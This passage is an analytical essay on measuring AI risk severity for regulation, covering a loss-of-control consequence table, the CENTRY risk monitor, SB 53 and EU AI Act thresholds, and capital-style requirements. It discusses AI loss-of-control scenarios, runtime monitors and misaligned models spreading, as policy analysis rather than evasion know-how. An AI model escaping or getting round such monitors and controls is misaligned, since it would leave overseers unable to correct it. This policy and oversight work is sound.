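The model includes six possible consequences of losing control. Each has a severity score and two or three safeguards that might stop it. The table uses the preprint's central estimates.

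| Consequence | Severity | Chance that every safeguard fails | Severity × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse of infrastructure | 8 | 22.5% | 1.80 |
| Social and economic breakdown | 7 | 27.5% | 1.93 |
| Shortages of resources | 8 | 22.5% | 1.80 |
| Permanent lock-in of non-human values | 9 | 39% | 3.51 |
| Human marginalisation, disempowerment or extinction | 10 | 22.75% | 2.28 |
| Worldwide chain of failures | 10 | 27.5% | 2.75 |

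The last column adds up to about 14.1. Multiplying that by the 12.8% probability of losing control gives 1.8, close to the published 1.85. The published figure therefore seems to include the 87% chance that people never lose control, although the preprint describes it as the severity if they do. If people do lose control, the same method gives about 14, on a scale that ends at 10. The total can exceed 10 because the model adds the scores of consequences that could happen together.

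Correcting this would not make the average meaningful, because the scores only rank outcomes and don't measure how much worse one is than another. On this scale, an outcome that includes human extinction is less than one and a half times as bad as an economic breakdown from which society could recover. If the outcome that includes extinction scored 1,000 instead of 10, the order of the six would barely change, but the expected severity would rise from 1.8 to about 31.

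### Severity in CENTRY's risk budgets

More sophisticated mathematics does not supply the missing scale. In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) propose a monitor that would continuously estimate the risk of an AI system in use and restrict the system when the risk exceeds a budget. They define risk as expected loss, where the loss is a single number combining the type and severity of the harm, the number of people and systems affected, and how quickly the effects could spread. Combining these requires a common scale, which they leave users to construct. A hospital that adopted the monitor would have to decide how many leaked patient records are as bad as one death.

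The budgets don't avoid the problem either, because they divide risk by source, such as the data, the hardware or the model, rather than by kind of harm. Each budget can include deaths, financial losses and privacy violations, which the user must already have combined.

In Banerjee and Raju's example, an AI assistant confidently tells a clinician, without any source, that two medicines need no special review when taken together. The monitor had assigned such an answer a probability of only 4%. It calculates a data risk of 0.977, above the threshold of 0.3, and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant may give another confident answer.

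The 0.977 rating is a probability, not an amount of harm. The monitor represents data risk by a hidden variable z, which it estimates to be 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the rating is the probability that z is above zero. This calculation doesn't depend on how many patients could be hurt. If z were known exactly, the rating would be 0 or 1, whether the worst outcome was a rash or a thousand deaths.

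Banerjee and Raju describe the example as illustrative and have not tested the framework experimentally. They prove that the framework can keep risks within their budgets with high probability, but only if its estimates are well calibrated against the true risks. Checking this calibration would require the scale of harm that users have yet to construct.

### Deaths "or" dollars in AI laws

Some AI rules place deaths and dollars side by side. Under California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, a risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. If the two thresholds are equally bad, the exchange rate between them is

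$1 billion / 50 people = $20 million per person

New York's RAISE Act and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contain similar definitions. The table uses 1,000 for OpenAI's "thousands" of people and $100 billion for its "hundreds of billions" of dollars.

| Definition | People killed or badly injured | Damage | Implied rate per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | $20 million |
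| RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025 | At least 100 | At least $1 billion | $10 million |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | About $100 million |

OpenAI's wording is loose enough to allow many other rates. With 5,000 people and $200 billion, the rate would be $40 million per person, and with 2,000 people and $500 billion, $250 million. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Moving from 100 people to California's 50 doubles the implied rate, even if nobody changed their mind about the value of a life.

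These rates shouldn't be read as considered judgments. A legislator who values a life at $5 million and one who values it at $50 million can both vote for SB 53 if they think that 50 deaths and $1 billion in damage are each serious enough to justify its requirements. They don't have to think that the two are equally serious. The thresholds are also round numbers, which suggests that nobody derived them from a rate.

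The treatment of injuries supports the same conclusion. All three definitions count a serious injury the same as a death, while FEMA counts ten injuries as one death. At FEMA's values, 50 injuries equal $58 million, about a seventeenth of SB 53's damage threshold. FEMA's figure also covers minor injuries, which explains part of the gap, but few people would consider a serious injury as bad as a death.

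The strongest evidence that SB 53 isn't based on an exchange rate between deaths and money is that it joins its thresholds for the two with "or". Suppose California's lawmakers valued a life at $20 million and wanted to cover every incident worse than $1 billion. They would want to include an incident with 40 deaths and $900 million in damage, which would amount to $1.7 billion. Under SB 53, that incident falls below both thresholds, while an incident with 51 deaths and no damage exceeds one of them. No exchange rate would produce this rule, because any exchange rate would allow deaths and damage to be added together.

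### A separate limit for each harm

A regulator can use the same idea deliberately and set a limit for each kind of harm. Koessler and colleagues suggest that AI companies and regulators could define separate limits for deaths, injuries and economic damage. For example, a regulator might require that an AI system raise the yearly probability

- of an event with 1,000 or more deaths by no more than one in a million, and
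- of a cyberattack costing $10 billion or more by no more than one in 10,000.

The system passes only if it meets both. (These numbers are made up.) Checking whether it passes does not require converting deaths into dollars, and a low risk of theft cannot compensate for a high risk of an epidemic.

Cyberattacks and epidemics can also happen without AI, so the limits refer to the increase that AI causes. Koessler and colleagues recommend stating this increase in absolute terms, since 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. They also point out that the baseline is often unclear. It could be, for example, a world without AI or a world with competitors' current models.

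Separate limits for each type of harm sort systems into acceptable and unacceptable, but don't fully rank them. If one system exceeds only the limit for deaths and another exceeds only the limit for damage, the limits don't determine which is worse. They can also give odd results near the boundary, such as passing a system that is just below ten limits but failing one that slightly exceeds a single limit and is otherwise harmless.

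The number of limits also affects which risks are allowed. US regulators used to limit the risks from a rocket launch's debris, toxic gases and blast separately, each to 30 in a million. In 2016 they replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million. A launch with risks of 60, 10 and 10 in a million would have failed under the old rule but passes under the new one. The regulators could combine the limits because all three hazards threaten people in the same way, which they could not have done if one limit had covered casualties and another the cost of damaged satellites.

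Koessler and colleagues list consistent spending on safety as an advantage of risk limits, but this depends on measuring different risks in the same unit. If the limits for cyberattacks and epidemics are in different units, a developer that has met both and has $10 million to spend cannot tell which risk to spend it on.

The exchange rate can also return when regulators consider costs. Many industries have two limits on risk. Risks above the upper one are unacceptable, and risks below the lower one need no further action. In between, a company must keep reducing the risk until the cost would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. To apply that test to a safeguard that costs $50 million and prevents two expected deaths, somebody has to decide whether $25 million per death prevented is too much.

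A regulator can't set a numerical limit on a harm that has no unit. Koessler and colleagues suggest starting with harms that are relatively easy to measure, such as deaths, but warn against neglecting disinformation and social disruption, for which regulators and companies first have to develop measures. A separate measure of public trust would only have to show reliably whether trust had fallen and whether AI was the cause, and would not have to be comparable with dollars or deaths.

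Koessler and colleagues also think current estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the sole basis for deciding whether a company may release a model. They recommend using risk limits mainly to help set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards, such as a given level of skill at helping to make a biological weapon. Developers can test for these abilities more reliably than they can estimate deaths or damage. Each threshold can cover a different ability, so developers can apply them without comparing the harms.

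## What do risk-based AI requirements lose without a common scale of loss?

A risk-based requirement gets stricter as the measured risk of the regulated activity rises. Bank capital rules work this way, and the EU also describes its AI rules as risk-based. A regulator that sets a separate limit for each kind of harm can decide whether an AI system is acceptable, but bank supervisors can do more because they measure risk in money. They can add up a bank's risks, compare banks, set requirements in proportion to risk, reward each reduction in risk, weigh a rule's cost against its benefit, and let outsiders check the result.

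### Two developers with different risks

Suppose that two AI developers, Alder and Birch, cause the following expected losses to society each year.

| Harm | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Damage from cyberattacks | $900 million | $300 million |
| Deaths from biological misuse | 20 | 80 |

Alder causes $600 million more damage and Birch causes 60 more deaths, so the two are equally risky if one death counts as $10 million. At any other value per death, one of them is riskier.

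| Value per death | Alder's total | Birch's total | Riskier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8.75 million | $1.075 billion | $1 billion | Alder |
| $10 million | $1.1 billion | $1.1 billion | Neither |
| $14.2 million | $1.184 billion | $1.436 billion | Birch |

Righetti used the lowest of these values in his study of epidemics, and the US Department of Transportation uses the highest. A regulator who refuses to choose a value cannot rank the developers. The developers are not tied, because a small reduction in one developer's risk would not settle which is safer, as in the small-improvement argument.

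We can sometimes compare risks without an exact dollar value for a death. If everyone agreed that a death counts as more than $10 million, Birch would be riskier than Alder whatever the exact figure. If Birch also caused more cyber damage, it would be riskier whatever value we gave a death.

Such clear cases become rarer as the regulator considers more kinds of harm. If a developer's risk of one kind is unrelated to its risk of another, the probability that one of two developers is worse on all k kinds is

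2 × (1/2)^k = 1 / 2^(k − 1)

A more capable AI model is probably more dangerous in several ways at once. If two models are drawn independently from a joint normal distribution of k risks, and each pair of risks has a correlation of 0.5, the probability that one model is more dangerous than the other on all k risks is 2 / (k + 1).

| Kinds of harm | Pairs a regulator can rank if risks are unrelated | Pairs a regulator can rank if the correlation is 0.5 |
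|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 40% |
| 6 | 3% | 29% |

With ten developers and four kinds of harm, the regulator could rank only about 6 of the 45 pairs of developers in the first case and 18 in the second.

### What a regulator can still do

| Use of a common scale | Without one | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up a firm's risks | Lost | Adding up risks of the same kind |
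| Comparing firms | Weakened | Ranking two firms when one is worse on every kind of harm |
| Setting strictness in proportion to risk | Replaceable for safeguards, lost for capital | Matching each safeguard to one kind of harm |
| Rewarding each reduction in risk | Weakened | Rewarding reductions in one kind of harm |
| Weighing cost against benefit | Weakened | Comparing safeguards that prevent the same kind of harm |
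| Letting outsiders audit the result | Weakened | Auditing each estimate separately |

Many safeguards address a single kind of harm, so a regulator can set how strict they are based on that harm alone. It can require Birch to screen biology questions more carefully and Alder to restrict hacking tools without comparing the two risks.

The level of oversight for a whole firm is harder to set. Suppose the regulator wants to divide ten inspectors between the developers in proportion to risk. Alder accounts for 75% of the cyber damage but 20% of the deaths, so it should get seven or eight inspectors based on cyber damage but two based on deaths. If each death is valued at $14.2 million, the two harms can be added together, and Alder should get four or five. A capital requirement raises the same problem because it has to be a single sum of money.

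Capital rules also reward a bank for every reduction in its measured risk by requiring less capital. A developer that already meets a fixed limit gains nothing by reducing risk further. The regulator could restore the incentive with a charge for each kind of harm, such as 10 cents per dollar of expected cyber damage and $1 million per expected death. But a developer would then pay as much for one expected death as for $10 million of expected cyber damage, so the charges would set an exchange rate between the two.

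Some safeguards reduce one risk and increase another. Suppose Birch lets only vetted customers use its best model. This prevents five expected deaths a year, but small firms can no longer use the model to find flaws in their own software, which adds $40 million a year in cyber damage. The restriction reduces total harm only if each death counts as more than $8 million of loss.

Without a common scale of loss, it is also harder to judge whether a safeguard is worth its cost. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that cost-benefit analysis is hard to apply to harms that nobody can quantify. If only one harm lacks a monetary value, a regulator can still calculate a break-even value for it. A safeguard that costs $30 million and prevents $15 million of damage and two deaths is worthwhile if the regulator values each death at $7.5 million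 or more. If the safeguard also protected public trust, there would be two unknown values and no single break-even figure.

Outsiders can check each estimate in these examples, but they can check a judgment that combines them only if the regulator has stated how it weighs deaths against dollars. Without that, an auditor with all the data could not tell whether the regulator was wrong to rate Birch "high risk" and Alder "medium risk".

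### How the EU's AI Act defines risk

The EU's AI Act is risk-based but has no common scale of loss. *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that riskier applications face stricter rules, while spam filters and most other applications face few or none.

*Article 3* of the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Banks use both too, but the Act's definition gives no unit for severity and no method of combining it with probability. The same article defines a "serious incident" as one that leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. California's SB 53 sets numbers of deaths and dollars, which imply an exchange rate between the two, though a meaningless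 one. Article 3 sets no such numbers, so nobody can derive a rate from it.

According to *Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept*, a research project on the Act, the word "risk" suggests a quantity, but the Act also covers risks to fundamental rights, which call for a qualitative judgment.

The Act avoids the problem for most AI systems by sorting them according to their use. Lawmakers put AI that screens job applicants in the same high-risk class as AI that helps run critical infrastructure. They only had to decide that both uses deserve strict rules, without calculating whether discrimination and power cuts do equal harm.

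In *Truly Risk Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Martin Ebers doubts that the Act is truly risk-based. He notes that risk generally means the likelihood that a hazard will cause harm. He criticises the Act for not analysing risks against benefits, for relying little on empirical evidence, and for using closed categories that lawmakers defined in advance. A common scale would help lawmakers compare risks with benefits, but even if every harm had a price, they could still ignore the evidence or fix the categories too early.

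### How AI companies estimate risk under the Code of Practice

The most advanced general-purpose models have too many uses to sort in this way, so their developers must assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks from the models' advanced capabilities. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which requires them to consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.

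Under the Code, a developer estimates the probability and severity of harm for each risk. It may express the estimate as a score such as "moderate", a matrix entry such as "unlikely" and "high impact", a probability distribution, or a range of probabilities with a range of damage in euros. Two developers could therefore both follow the Code and still report estimates that can't be compared, even for the same kind of harm. Suppose Alder calls its cyber risk "moderate" and Birch reports a 0.5% to 1% chance of €1 billion to €5 billion in damage. Birch's expected loss is between €5 million and €50 million, but a reader can't tell from "moderate" whether Alder's is higher or lower.

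The developer then compares its estimates with criteria it set in advance, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. For each of the four risks, the criteria must include measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one the model has not reached. The developer must also leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and safeguards that fail.

This part of the Code works without a common scale, because each risk has its own tiers. But the Code also requires the "overall systemic risk" to be acceptable, and leaves each developer to describe and justify how it decides this. The simplest rule would be to accept the overall risk whenever every separate risk is acceptable. Suppose a developer tolerates a yearly probability of up to 1% for each of four kinds of catastrophe, and its model has a 0.9% probability of causing each. All four pass. If the events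 are independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − 0.009)^4 ≈ 3.5%

This model would exceed a 2% limit on the overall probability of a catastrophe. Such a limit would not require comparing the severity of different harms, but it would treat an epidemic, a destructive cyberattack and a lasting loss of control as equally bad.

Elsewhere, the Code avoids comparing different harms. A developer can skip some work on a new model if it is "similarly safe or safer" than an older one that has already passed. The developer makes this comparison separately for each risk, so a new model that is safer in biology but more dangerous in cybersecurity can qualify only for biology. Normally, a developer must also update its report on its most capable models every six months. It can skip that update on grounds of similar safety only if the comparison holds for every systemic risk it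 has identified. A regulator can likewise rank Alder and Birch when one is worse on everything.

The deadlines for reporting incidents also differ by type of harm.

| Incident involving the model | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

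A data breach may still be spreading when the developer discovers it, so an early report can prevent more damage. A regulator can set strict requirements for urgent harms without deciding that they are the most severe. The Code's requirements therefore don't imply that a data breach is worse than a death.

### Enforcement in 2026

According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the EU's AI Office began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can request information, test models itself, require safeguards, restrict or recall a model, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The Commission still prefers discussions with developers, and reports that most of the relevant developers have signed the Code. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests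 for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

None of these powers requires the office to put a monetary value on a harm. The maximum penalty depends on the size of the firm rather than on the harm, as with data-protection fines.

Comparing developers is difficult even within one kind of harm. In October 2026, GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* found that developers test for biological risks with different methods, baselines and reporting formats. It recommends a standard format for reporting how much a model helps someone who wants to cause biological harm. Ziosi and colleagues add that some developers measure a model's risk only against their own previous model or a competitor's. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every comparison can look reassuring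 while the total risk rises.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that developers also make value judgments that look like technical details. When OpenAI tested its GPT-6 Astra model for dangerous abilities, it counted refusals as successes, on the assumption that the model could have helped. This is a cautious choice, but it affects the score. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and 30 wrongly, and refuses the other 30. Its score is 70% if refusals count as successes, 40% if they count as failures and 57% if the developer leaves them out.

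Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points at which developers make such judgments. Developers would have to explain each choice but could still decide for themselves. The list could include how a developer weighs cyber risks against biological ones when it accepts the overall risk. Outsiders could then challenge the weights, although the list would not show which weights were right.

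### A capital requirement for AI developers

A more direct way to borrow from banking is to make AI developers hold capital against the harm that misaligned models could do. A regulator could set the requirement as a percentage of the revenue from each model, with higher percentages for models that are more capable or harder to verify:

required capital = percentage for the model's tier × revenue

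Suppose the capital requirement is 10% of revenue for a general-purpose model that has passed independent tests and 30% for a highly capable one whose behaviour nobody can verify. The regulator could then calculate, without a loss distribution, that a developer with $10 billion of revenue would need $1 billion of capital for the first model or $3 billion for the second.

Judging whether the capital is enough does require a common scale of loss. $3 billion would cover many cyberattacks but less than 1% of a $500 billion catastrophe. Supporters could reply that the requirement is meant to influence behaviour, not to pay for every loss. If capital costs the developer 10% a year, moving to the lower tier, which requires $2 billion less, saves it $200 million a year, so it would spend up to that amount on making its model safer.

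Whether $200 million is the right incentive depends on the monetary value of the harm that the improvement prevents. If the improvement prevented $4 billion of expected harm a year, the incentive would be a twentieth of the benefit to society, and if it prevented $50 million, the incentive would be four times too large. A regulator that only wants developers to be more careful than they are now can use rough percentages, but it cannot claim that those percentages are proportionate to the risk.

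Revenue is also a poor substitute for the size of a loan, because the harm a model causes can far exceed the revenue it brings in. If capital requirements were based on revenue, a developer that released a model for free download or used a powerful one only internally would need no capital for it, however dangerous it was.

### Safety buffers without money

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a system for models that AI developers use internally. It imitates macro-prudential regulation, which addresses dangers that build up across an industry. Instead of holding capital, developers of riskier models would have to isolate them from networks, restrict their tools, slow their deployment or pay for more independent audits.

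Three scores would determine how strict these controls are. The first estimates how far the damage from a misaligned model could spread:

effective compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest level in the industry. Another score adds up the hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, with more weight for independent testers and those with better access. Mehta's provisional weights count one hour with full access to the model's internal workings as much as five hours of asking it questions. The remaining score, also from 0 to 1, measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

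The scores are not measured in dollars or deaths, so the regulator can calculate them without an exchange rate between harms. But they also omit differences between harms. Two models with the same compute, autonomy and reach get the same compute-at-risk, even if only one can give instructions for making a pathogen. A developer could also log most of its testing hours on cyberattacks and leave biological dangers almost untested. Mehta suggests discounting repeated tests of the same weaknesses, which would reduce this problem.

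The autonomy and reach scores are relative, so if a competitor releases a model with twice the reach of any earlier one, every other model's reach score halves, although none of them has become safer. Mehta considers this appropriate. A relative scale helps a regulator find the most dangerous models at a given time, but makes it harder to notice when all models are becoming more dangerous.

Mehta's system also includes a central office that would receive reports of dangerous abilities and security failures. It would sort them by severity and pass them to separate expert groups for cyber, biological and chemical, loss-of-control and security threats. The groups could work without comparing harms, but the office would need at least a rough ranking if two serious reports arrived together and it could act quickly on only one.

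Monetary estimates matter again when someone has to decide how strict the controls should be. Mehta proposes that the law require cost-benefit reviews to keep the rules from slowing useful research too much. A review could compare the cost of a month's delay with the harm it prevents only if someone had put a price on that harm.

Mehta acknowledges several limits to the comparison with banks. Auditors cannot check a model's capability against a balance sheet, and no market continuously prices a developer's risk. Central banks can lend to banks in a crisis, but no institution can reverse the spread of a misaligned AI system. Ratios and tiers could therefore give a false impression of rigour. Mehta proposes treating the scores as tentative measurements and testing them in exercises, such as a simulated theft of a model. These exercises could show whether the system speeds up a response, but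 not whether a model with twice the score is twice as dangerous.

### Basel I and the case for simple categories

Bank regulators once set capital requirements without loss distributions. In 1988 the Basel Committee agreed on its first capital standard, Basel I, which sorted loans into a few broad categories and gave each a risk weight. The main weights were 0% for loans to the governments of countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, 20% for loans to their banks, 50% for home mortgages and 100% for loans to companies. Banks needed capital equal to at least 8% of their weighted loans, so a $100 loan to a company required $8 of capital, whether the company was very safe or close to bankruptcy.

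Basel II let banks use their own models, which gave them a new way to reduce their capital requirements. Mehta notes that banks choose favourable assumptions to lower their risk-weighted assets, the sum of their exposures after each is multiplied by its risk weight. A bank can also change its model at a convenient time. JPMorgan Chase adopted a new model in January 2012, after one unit's trades had pushed the bank over its VaR limit. The new model roughly halved the unit's VaR, and the unit lost about $6 billion that year.

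The Basel Committee responded with an "output floor", under which a bank's risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5% of what the Committee's standard method gives. If the standard method gives $100 billion and the bank's model gives $50 billion, the bank must use $72.5 billion. At a capital ratio of 8%, it needs $5.8 billion instead of $4 billion. The Committee went further for operational risk and abolished banks' models.

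This history suggests that AI regulators might do better with simple categories and fixed limits than with elaborate estimates of loss. Simple rules are easy to apply and leave firms fewer assumptions to manipulate. The argument is stronger for AI than for banks because data on severe AI harms are much scarcer. If experts' probability estimates differ 200-fold, a developer can choose a low estimate and defend it.

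Basel I used rough risk weights instead of a loss distribution, but it still had a common scale because it measured every loan in money. Its weights implied that $100 lent to a company was as risky as $500 lent to a bank in a rich country, so a supervisor could add the two together. An AI regulator has no corresponding amount to multiply by a weight. It can label one model "high risk" for cyberattacks and another for biology, but it can't add those labels up or convert them into a capital requirement.

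Firms can also game simple categories. Under Basel I, a company loan with a 0.1% chance of default required the same capital as one with a 3% chance, but the riskier loan paid more interest. Banks therefore had a reason to sell their safest company loans and keep the riskier ones. Ziosi and colleagues warn that AI companies could likewise exploit the definitions and thresholds that determine which rules apply to them.

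Categories can also be badly wrong. Under Basel I, the risk weight on long-term loans to South Korean banks fell from 100% to 20% when the country joined the OECD in December 1996. A year later, South Korea was in a financial crisis. Regulators could learn from such mistakes because most banks survived them and defaults provide new evidence every year. If an AI system that could cause a catastrophe were put in the wrong category, regulators might not notice until the catastrophe happened.

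Fixed limits carry over to AI better than risk weights do, because each limit can apply to a single kind of harm. Ziosi and colleagues give two examples. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely must have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable.

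AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead of a common scale of loss. Ziosi and colleagues point out that these thresholds measure whether harm is possible, and often leave out how many people might try to cause it. They are also poorly suited to harms that do not depend mainly on a model's abilities, such as violations of fundamental rights. A regulator also cannot use them to decide how much capital a developer should hold.

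Regulators could also apply an output floor to AI, one kind of harm at a time. Mehta suggests requiring developers to publish a score from a standard method alongside their own, and letting independent auditors check both. Suppose a model scores 20% on its developer's own test of its ability to help with biological weapons, and 60% on a regulator's standard test. If the floor were 72.5% of the standard score, the developer would have to choose its safeguards as if the model had scored at least 43.5%. The regulator could do this without putting a monetary value on deaths, but it would need a separate standard test for each kind of harm.
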